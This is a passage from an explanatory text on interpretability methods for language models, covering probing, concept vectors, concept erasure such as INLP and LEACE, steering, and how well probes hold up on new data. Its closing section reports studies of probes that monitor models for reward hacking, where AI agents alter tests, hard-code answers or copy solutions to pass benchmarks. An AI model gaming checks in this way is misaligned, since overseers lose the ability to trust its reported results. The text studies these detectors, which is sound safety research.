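The study covered BERT and three versions of wav2vec2: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech, and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. The data came from 100 hours of audiobooks, with about 180,000 tokens for BERT and 230,000 short stretches of sound for the speech models. The features for the speech models were speech sounds, speaker identity, grammatical features, fastText word vectors, and acoustic measurements such as pitch.

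In the original model and the transcription model, the speaker's identity explained less of the variation in the activations than the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements did at every layer, even though the speaker was easy to decode. But in the top layers of the speaker model, the regression explained almost none of the variation without the speaker's identity, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from these layers with more than trivial accuracy. A property can therefore be decodable even when it accounts for a tiny part of the activations. Such a property may still affect the output, as case B of the two-number example shows.

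Shen and colleagues then examined whether grammar is decodable only because it can be inferred from the words, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. In BERT, the original wav2vec2 and the transcription model, lexical features contributed more than grammatical ones. But removing the grammatical features increased the unexplained variation even when the word vectors were kept, so Shen and colleagues conclude that grammar makes its own contribution.

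This conclusion is plausible, but the controls don't rule out other explanations. The grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, which a model can represent without representing any grammar. BERT receives each token's position as input. The fastText vectors are also an imperfect substitute for the words themselves. A linear classifier predicted the part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, while looking up each word's most frequent tag gave about 90% in Zhang and Bowman's study, although with different tags and texts. Some of what looks like grammar's contribution may therefore be information about words that the fastText vectors lack.

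A feature group's measured contribution also depends on its size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as in the acoustic group, the lexical contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. The ranking of different groups is therefore uncertain. Comparing the same group across models is safer. Such a comparison shows, for example, that fine-tuning for transcription increased the contributions of both words and grammar.

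### Checks to run

Suppose the restaurant chain's analyst wants to check whether a CAV for long waits actually represents long waits. The most useful data to add are hard negatives, which are examples that lack the concept but have the features that usually occur with it. In this case, they are angry reviews without a wait, which would have corrected case C. Calm reviews that mention a wait are equally useful additions to the positive examples. To find co-occurring features that nobody has thought of, the analyst can run the classifier on reviews without a wait and read the ones it wrongly labels as having one, as in the false-positive experiment.

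The analyst should also report accuracy separately for the cases that break the usual pattern. Kumar and colleagues turn this accuracy into a spuriousness score:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the probe / accuracy of a clean probe)|

Both accuracies are measured only on the unusual cases. The clean probe is trained on reviews that are all angry or all calm, so it cannot benefit from anger. If the analyst's probe is right in 60% of the unusual cases and the clean probe in 90%, the score is 0.33. A score near zero suggests that the probe does not depend on anger, but it does not measure whether the probe depends on companions that the analyst has not labelled.

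The analyst can test the direction itself with matched pairs of reviews. They take reviews that don't mention a wait, add a sentence such as "We waited an hour for a table", and subtract the original activation from the new one. The CAV should have a clearly positive cosine similarity to these differences. Adding any sentence changes the activations, so the analyst also needs control pairs with an equally long sentence about something else, such as the colour of the walls. The pairs should vary in wording and in where the sentence appears, because repeating one edit would only test that edit. If there are enough good pairs, their average difference can replace the CAV.

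The analyst should then compare the CAV with those for related concepts, such as anger, high prices and prompt service. If the CAV for long waits is most similar to the one for prompt service, it probably stands for the speed of service in general. Each concept needs its own negative examples in this comparison, because sharing them can make unrelated CAVs look similar. Two mean-difference CAVs that are pure noise will have a similarity of about 0.5 if they share a negative set and all sets are the same size, since half of the noise in each comes from the shared examples. Comparing CAVs computed for the same concept from separate sets of examples shows the highest similarity to expect.

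For the TCAV test, it is best to choose several layers in advance and report the results for all of them, alongside the scores of random directions at each layer. If the sign differs between layers, the result is unclear, even if some of the scores are highly significant.

The test also needs several different kinds of negative set. Redrawing random reviews 500 times measures how much the score varies by chance, but not how much it depends on using random reviews. The analyst could use random reviews, reviews of similar length, and angry reviews that don't mention a wait as separate negative sets. If waiting scores high against random reviews but has no consistent effect against angry ones, the original score probably reflected the model's response to anger.

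## Testing whether the model uses the property

Even if the direction for long waits passes all these checks, the model may not use it to predict the star rating. To find out, researchers can train a model on a task that doesn't require the property and see whether a probe still decodes it, or they can change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### Properties that cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTM networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built control datasets in which a property never varies. In one, the main verbs of both sentences are always in the past tense, so tense cannot help a network choose between the three answers. In Belinkov's notation, a control task changes the labels for the probe g, while a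 control dataset changes the data used to train the original model f.

For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary examples. The table shows the accuracy of MLP probes on one type of LSTM. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Trained word vectors: ordinary data | Trained word vectors: control data | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: control data |
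|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes detected the property almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task. Much of their accuracy came from the word vectors, which another model had learned beforehand. But even networks that started from random word vectors encoded the properties equally well whether or not they were useful for the task.

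A parser supplied the tense and number labels, which matched those in the probing data only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense probably slipped into the control data. An artificial task in the same paper avoids this problem. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe still detected the c well above chance. When they made the network smaller, it solved the task about as well as before, but the probe's accuracy fell. This suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information that the task does not require.

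### Edits that correct the model

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues had found evidence on the other side. Their paper, *Under the Hood* (2018), studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model gave the wrong form "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". Probes for the verb's number did worse on sentences that the model got wrong. This difference already appeared at the subject, before any misleading noun, so the model seemed to have stored the number badly from the start.

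They therefore stopped the model after the subject, let the probe predict singular or plural, and moved the activations a little towards the correct answer. For a logistic probe with weights w, this edit is

h' = h + η(y − p)w

Here y is 1 if the verb should be singular and 0 if it should be plural, p is the probe's probability for singular, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. If the correct answer is singular and the probe gives it a probability of 0.3, the activation moves by 0.35w. The edit is a finite step along the probe's normal vector, and the step is longer when p is further from y.

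The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. The share of sentences with the right verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In the example, the model now gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability than the wrong form. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

This improvement is better evidence than a loss of accuracy, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse but few make it better. The edit used the correct answer, so it doesn't show how the model finds the number by itself, but it does show that later steps respond to number information in the place where the probe found it.

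### Iterative nullspace projection

Erasure experiments remove a property from a model's representations and check whether the model does worse, as it should if it needs the property. The early experiments used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed in *Null It Out* (2020), mainly to remove gender and similar attributes from word vectors and classifiers.

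1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the classifier's weight vectors.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

For a single weight vector w of length 1, the second step is

h' = h − (w · h)w

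If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3, 1), then w · h is 2.6 and h' is (1.44, −1.08). After this step, the classifier's weighted sum is zero for every activation, including this one. The vectors for which a classifier's weighted sums are all zero form its nullspace, which gives the method its name.

One round of removal is rarely enough. In the earlier example from neuroscience, two groups differ only in the first of two numbers, but the best classifier has the weights (1, 2). Removing the direction (1, 2) leaves part of the difference in place, so a new classifier would still be right 90% of the time.

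Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the word vectors of 7,500 words with the strongest male associations and 7,500 with the strongest female ones. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's activations and then ran BERT's word-prediction layer on the result.

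A drop in accuracy can have causes other than the loss of the property, so the experiment includes two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as INLP, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. The other restores the property by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each erased activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage. The table gives percentages of correct answers. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.0% or 94.1% of the words correctly.

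| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words, property erased | Words, random directions removed | Words, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Name type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
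| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe detected whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was erased. Erasing dependency labels (the word's grammatical relation to its head) reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, even though the probe for these labels was the least accurate of the six. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word-prediction accuracy was only 0.085.

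That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With six properties, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. Accuracy was also always lower for properties where INLP removed more directions. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little of them. For dependency labels, removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much, and restoring the labels brought it back to only 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the different numbers of directions make it hard to compare properties. The restoration control is also generous, because correct labels help predict words even when nothing is missing, and adding them to intact activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

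In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which explains the 94% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy before any erasure was about 57%. Erasing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so it is less clear that BERT does not use this information in the setting it was trained for. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information hurt function words most. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. This makes sense because there are few determiners to choose from but thousands of nouns.

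Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers to re-examine the order in which BERT seemed to process language, with parts of speech first. Erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12 when the words were visible, and around layer 3 and again at layer 12 when they were masked. Being able to decode a property from an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the property matters only there. But erasing a property from an early layer can understate its role, because later layers may rebuild what is missing. When the words were visible, erasing parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

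### Smaller erasures

Two later methods remove far fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection as a replacement for INLP. Mean projection removes the mean-difference direction. For a property with several labels, it removes one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other examples to the average for that label.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal but changes the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, proves that this is exactly what is needed: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if all labels have the same average activation, and some linear classifier can if they don't. For a property with two labels, the formula simplifies to

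r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector Σ⁻¹δ points in the direction of the best classifier's weights. Haufe and colleagues call these weights the filter and δ the pattern. LEACE uses the filter to measure how strongly an activation expresses the concept, then subtracts that amount along the pattern.

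In the example from neuroscience, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, 2). LEACE subtracts x₁ + 2x₂ from the first number, so (3, −0.5) becomes (1, −0.5). The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | What becomes of (x₁, x₂) | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | its part along (2, −1) | 0.53 | 90% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3.42 | 50% |
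| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 3.27 | 50% |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 2.67 | 50% |

INLP succeeds only after removing both numbers, even though the groups differ in only one direction. Mean projection keeps the second number. LEACE also keeps the part of the first number that is predictable from the second, so the two numbers remain correlated as they were within each group.

### The 2025 re-run

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after erasure and, for comparison, after removal of the same number of random directions.

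| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than the actual erasure for two of the three properties, probably because of the number of directions removed. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine parts of speech. Random directions almost never overlap completely, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions of the activation, and 765 leave only three. INLP's own directions can overlap, so removing them leaves slightly more of the activation. The control failed because INLP had removed almost everything, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the model uses these properties.

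Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. New linear probes were then about as accurate as always guessing the most common label, while removing the same number of random directions hardly affected word prediction. The remaining drops of 4 to 29 points are therefore much better evidence that BERT uses these properties.

The restoration control also favoured the newer methods. With dependency labels restored, accuracy reached 96.8% after mean projection but 87.1% after INLP. However, to attach the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove part of BERT's prediction layer, which reduced accuracy to nearly zero before retraining, so part of the recovery must come from the retraining.

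Several of the original conclusions still hold. BERT's word predictions do depend on parts of speech and dependency labels, or on something closely tied to them, but much less than first estimated. Erasing dependency labels lowers prediction accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87. Erasure also still harmed predictions of function words more than those of other words in the re-run, particularly for determiners and conjunctions.

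Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not run the same test on the result for phrase boundaries because they could not get the data. But here the crudeness of INLP supports the original conclusion, since it probably removed more than necessary and word prediction still did not suffer. The result holds only for the last layer and for visible words.

Probe accuracy also still seems to be a poor guide to importance. Of the three properties in the re-run, the probe was most accurate for coarse parts of speech (92.4%), but erasing them did the least damage. Three properties and a single run are not enough to show that accuracy and importance are uncorrelated. The narrower claim that high accuracy does not mean the model uses the property needs only one clear counterexample, and the networks trained on control datasets provide several.

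### What remains after LEACE

The LEACE guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation entry is −2 for half of the reviews that mention a wait, 2 for the other half, and 0 for all other reviews. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet an MLP can recognise a wait perfectly from the entry's absolute value, and so can any later non-linear layer of the original model. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

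Even a linear output layer can use this kind of information if it chooses between several words. If three words have the scores h, −h and 1, the layer chooses the third when h is 0 but not when h is −2 or 2. So although a drop in accuracy after LEACE can be evidence that the model uses the property, the absence of a drop does not prove that the model ignores it.

Erasure can also succeed overall but fail within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be impossible to predict across all professions but still predictable among nurses. Erasure may be incomplete on new data, because their averages won't be exactly equal. In the re-run, new probes after LEACE scored 14.3% on dependency labels, slightly more than the 11.4% from always guessing the most common label.

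According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier non-linear erasure methods have limited guarantees and often erase concepts incompletely. The paper proposes a method with a non-linear guarantee, which requires the remaining representation to be independent of the concept.

### A tiny step, an erasure and a push

TCAV's tiny step, an erasure and a finite push along the same direction can give different results, as the three cases from the comparison of probing and TCAV show. Each case has two activation entries, a₁ and a₂, and the class score is 3 × a₂. In case A, the concept shifts only a₁. In case B, it shifts a₂ very slightly. In case C, the concept itself shifts a₁, while anger, which accompanies it, shifts a₂. The push in the table is as long as the average difference between inputs with and without the concept.

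| Case | Sensitivity to a tiny step | Class score after erasing the direction | Change in class score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | unchanged | 0 |
| B | 3 | the same for every input | 0.6 |
| C | 1.8 | changed | 4.5 |

In case B, the concept accounts for about 1% of the variation in a₂, but erasure removes the whole direction, including everything that determines the class score. Mean projection and LEACE do the same here, and a random-direction control would not reveal the problem in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A large erasure effect therefore shows that the model depends on the direction, which may carry much more than the concept. The push gives the right effect size because its length matches the concept's real effect on the activations.

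All three methods fail in case C because the direction contains both anger and waiting, so they change both together. Kumar and colleagues found this impurity in methods that erase a probe's direction, and choosing a different intervention can't fix it.

A tiny step also misses effects that level off. If a clearer complaint raises the one-star score only up to a certain point, a review far beyond that point has a sensitivity of zero, even though erasing the complaint would lower the score.

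Besides risking unrealistic activations, a finite push has the drawback of changing an activation's direction and length at the same time. For example, adding a vector of length 4 at a right angle to an activation of length 3 rotates the activation and increases its length to 5. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* treats these as separate effects and finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine them.

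### Measuring the quality of an edit

Before drawing conclusions from an edit, a researcher should check whether it changed the intended property and whether it left other properties unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They edited the activations to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), then used separate validation probes to read the edited activations.

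If an edit is meant to turn singular into plural, its completeness is the probability that a validation probe then gives to plural. If it is meant to erase number, the probe should be undecided, so completeness is

c = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the probability of singular. A second score, s, measures how little the edit changes what a probe reads about the other noun ("keys"). Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, but it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure. Reliability combines the two scores as 2cs/(c + s), which is low if either of them is low.

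| Method in the last layer | Aim | Completeness | Other noun preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | swap, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | swap, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erase, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erase, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but instead of removing their directions, it pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM changes every entry of the activation by a small fixed amount to mislead an MLP probe. The non-linear swaps were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was more reliable in the last three layers. This may mean that BERT represents grammatical number less linearly in earlier layers.

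Canby and colleagues conclude that swapping a property is a better test than erasing it. They suggest this is because English has nouns with the opposite number but none without number. The argument is reasonable, but their measure also disadvantages erasure. If a probe assigns 99% probability to its answer for every sentence after an erasure but is right only half of the time, its answers carry no information about number, yet completeness would be just 0.02. The validation probes were never trained on erased activations, so their confidence on those activations may mean little.

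The more reliable methods generally also changed BERT's choice of verb more. BERT had chosen the correct verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of those choices. In the last layer, however, BERT predicts the verb almost directly from the activation at the blank, so the directions for subject number and verb number may be nearly the same.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends these measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and also applies them to the much smaller Pythia-70M. It tests both on agreement and several other grammatical phenomena. Its method, HDMI, achieves perfect completeness and is more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM in most of the tests. Completeness is measured with validation probes, so these scores reflect the quality of the edit, and its effect on the model's output has to be measured separately.

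### One vector, four tasks

Naming a direction after a concept assumes that a larger step along it means more of that concept. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space and combines concepts by adding their directions.

In November 2026, John Hewitt, who had helped to develop the structural probe and control tasks, published counterexamples to both parts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector v and four strengths for use in

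h' = h + αv

The vector steered the language model towards a different task at each of the four strengths α, and not towards the other three. One task was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task and whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

A researcher who tested v at only one strength would have named it after one of four behaviours, and a good result would have seemed to confirm the name. TCAV can have the same problem because it tests only a tiny step. Researchers should therefore test a direction at several strengths and in combination with other directions before giving it a meaning.

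Hewitt found these vectors with an optimiser, so they may not be typical. Activations have thousands of entries, which allows for many unusual directions, and a CAV calculated from ordinary examples might never change its meaning with its strength. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in such spaces are odd too, and that trained vectors steer better than averages do. The experiments show that not every direction has one fixed meaning, but they don't show how often an ordinary CAV's meaning changes with its strength.

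There is also a good case for linear structure. Linear probes succeed on many properties, and Zhang and McCoy's filler-role formula explained much of the variation in language models' activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found linear directions. In its experiments, steering was more effective when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were further apart. Steering was unreliable when the behaviour had no coherent direction.

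Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. He distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong form, that they represent all concepts linearly. His experiments do not contradict the weak form. The weak form is enough for probing and TCAV, provided that the researcher tests each direction instead of assuming that the concept is linear.

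### Influence and decodability

Decodable properties often have no influence on the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the converse question of whether properties that influence the output are decodable. It used 12 simple tasks, such as forming the past tense or naming a country's capital, and six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The steering vector for each task was the difference between the average activations for prompts with correct and with incorrect worked examples. Nadaf measured decodability with the logit lens, applying the model's output layer to an earlier activation and checking whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

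Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers were correct, and used the same threshold for the lens. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable although the lens failed at every layer, and only 3 showed the reverse. The vectors worked best in early layers, while the lens detected answers only in layers near the end of the model.

The title overstates this result, because the logit lens is not a trained probe. It can detect an answer only in the form the model would use to output it, and a probe might well have found the same answer in another form. The steering vector also carries information from the worked examples, while the lens was applied to activations from prompts without any. Nadaf's result is good evidence that a direction can influence the output without resembling the answer, but it does not show that the relevant information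 is undecodable.

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, found a positive connection when they compared different positions in the same text. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned about how to move through a small grid. Their measure, loudness, starts from the average effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final layer, which is the same kind of derivative as in TCAV but averaged over many inputs. They use this average to translate each activation into word probabilities, then add up the probabilities of direction words such as "left".

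Loudness, which can be computed without labels, predicted where probes would succeed. A linear probe trained on random positions of GPT-OSS-20B predicted the model's next move with 75.1% accuracy at the loudest positions and 65.5% at random ones (chance is 25%). For Qwen, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. The trend remained after Dimofte and colleagues excluded all direction words and their neighbours. It also appeared when the probe predicted which side of the model's agent the goal was on, a label taken from the grid rather than the model's answer.

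The translated activations were close to chance in GPT-OSS-20B, at 26.6%, when used directly as a classifier. They showed where information about direction was available, but identifying the direction required a trained probe. Choosing a layer by loudness was also not clearly better than choosing a middle layer, so loudness is mainly useful for choosing positions.

This result is consistent with the lack of correlation in amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues compared different properties at the same layer, where a property can be easy to decode simply because the input words reveal it. Dimofte and colleagues compared the same property at different positions, which keeps the difficulty of the probing task roughly constant. They make no causal claims and did not erase the direction information at loud positions to test whether the model then moves differently.

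## Checking a probe on new data

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset. This shows whether the probe has merely memorised its training examples, but it is a weak test of whether the probe has learned the property. The training and test examples share the same sources, topics and annotators, so any accidental regularity that helped the probe in training will probably help it in the test too.

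Suppose the restaurant chain's analyst collects reviews from five branches, and most complaints about waiting come from the branch at the railway station. A probe that reacts to mentions of trains would do well on held-out reviews from these five branches and badly on reviews from a new branch. The analyst can detect this problem by training the probe on reviews from some branches and testing it on reviews from the others, but not by splitting all the reviews at random.

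### New wording, new languages and surface features

Another corpus differs from the probe's training data in many ways at once. If a test changes only the genre, the language or the wording, a failure is easier to explain.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these tests to probes for harmful prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts. But probes trained on harmful prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset recognised at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench dataset. They still classified 89% to 95% of new harmless prompts correctly, so they were labelling nearly everything harmless. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, while HarmBench consists of harmful instructions.

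To test the role of wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, this share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

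Another check is to train a classifier on surface features alone. Wang and colleagues trained one on counts of words and short word sequences, and its accuracy within a dataset was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The held-out test therefore required no understanding of harm, though this result doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words. When asked directly, the language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly, so they could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even where the probes could not.

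These accuracies may exaggerate the failure, because they depend on a fixed threshold. A probe can still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones even if all its scores on new data fall below the threshold. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

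*Rift* (2026) tests a lie-detection probe in languages it was not trained on. The probe was trained only in English, but it detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, at about 73 tokens compared with 43, so the probe could have relied on length. The result held when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. These tests make English vocabulary and prompt length unlikely explanations, although the probe might still detect the request to lie instead of the lie itself.

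### Language proficiency across learner corpora

In April 2026, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared the two kinds of test on a large scale in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language. The labels were levels of the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged C1 and C2 because nearly all the C2 essays came from two corpora.

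The 6,049 essays came from nine corpora in Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. The activations came from seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors and had 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. At every fifth layer, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained five types of probe:

- linear regression, which treats the levels as equally spaced numbers
- ordinal regression, which learns the spacing
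- logistic regression, which treats the levels as separate classes
- an MLP that predicts a number
- an MLP that predicts a class

The surface baseline was a set of decision trees that received only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

The study measured success with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

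Here O_ij is the number of essays at level i that the probe assigned to level j, and E_ij is the number expected if the same predictions were matched to essays at random. A perfect probe scores 1, and random matching gives 0 on average. Mistaking an A1 essay for B2, three levels higher, counts nine times as much as mistaking it for A2.

In the easier test, the researchers held out 20% of the essays from all nine corpora. In the harder one, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, and repeated this for each corpus.

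| Predictor | Same corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| MLP classifier on Qwen3-8B, best layer | 0.740 | 0.473 |
| Linear regression on E5-Large, best layer | 0.640 | 0.520 |

On new corpora, the probes' average lead over the surface features fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The lead may be even smaller, since the results listed for the seven models average about 0.36 on new corpora, not 0.379. A linear probe on a much smaller model also did better on new corpora than the probe that was best within the corpora. However, the figures for the best layers are somewhat optimistic, and no layer or type of probe was reliably best on new corpora.

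The composition of the corpora suggests that the probes learned to recognise which corpus an essay comes from. In the Italian corpus, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1. In one of the English corpora, all the essays answer the same question and about three quarters are at B2 or higher. A probe that recognises the corpus can therefore make a good guess at an essay's level without assessing the writing.

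The labels differ too. One corpus averages the scores of three raters, another uses pairwise comparisons of essays by a crowd of 37 judges, and a third uses the level of the learner's course. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of these labels, so part of the drop may come from the labels rather than the probes.

Five of the corpora are the only ones in their language, so leaving one of them out changes the language, the topics and the rating method together. We can't tell from the study which change hurt performance most. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan mention an earlier study in which probes reached a QWK of about 0.67 on new essay questions, with all essays written by American students. So a new topic alone may hurt performance less than all three changes together, though the two studies used different models and data.

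Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a measure of proficiency that works across languages. That is a fair judgement of these probes, but the activations may still contain such a measure, because a probe can miss a general direction when a more specific one fits its training data better.

### Probes as detectors

Developers now also use probes to monitor language models for deception, misuse and cheating. Such a detector has to work on inputs unlike its training data and rarely raise false alarms. It can rely on a consistent by-product of the behaviour, even if the model does not use that by-product. Detectors also add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

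*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs with three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. Typical signs were that the model recognised an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory. The first two can occur without cheating, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as reward hacking.

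Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples, as for a mean-difference CAV. Long agent tasks differ from these examples much more than a held-out split would, and Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data. The probes also detected cases that a second language model missed when given the first model's written reasoning.

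To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that strongly activate it. One describes computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes an image program that cheated by hiding information in its output. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measure in general, not just in code. But both texts describe cheating rather than being examples of it, so a detector built on this direction might also react to an agent that reports or fixes a loophole. Such cases would make good hard negatives. The word "know" in the title is also stronger than this evidence supports, since the texts show what activates the direction but not how the model uses it.

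Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* that a detector's performance depends heavily on how its labels are defined. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. A GPT-5.4 judge checked most of these for shortcuts such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, and a fixed rule labelled the rest as honest. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has attempted a shortcut without success. If only successful shortcuts count as positive, the detector learns to treat this case as honest. Jiang and colleagues therefore labelled attempted and successful shortcuts separately, and found that training on attempted shortcuts substantially improved detection.

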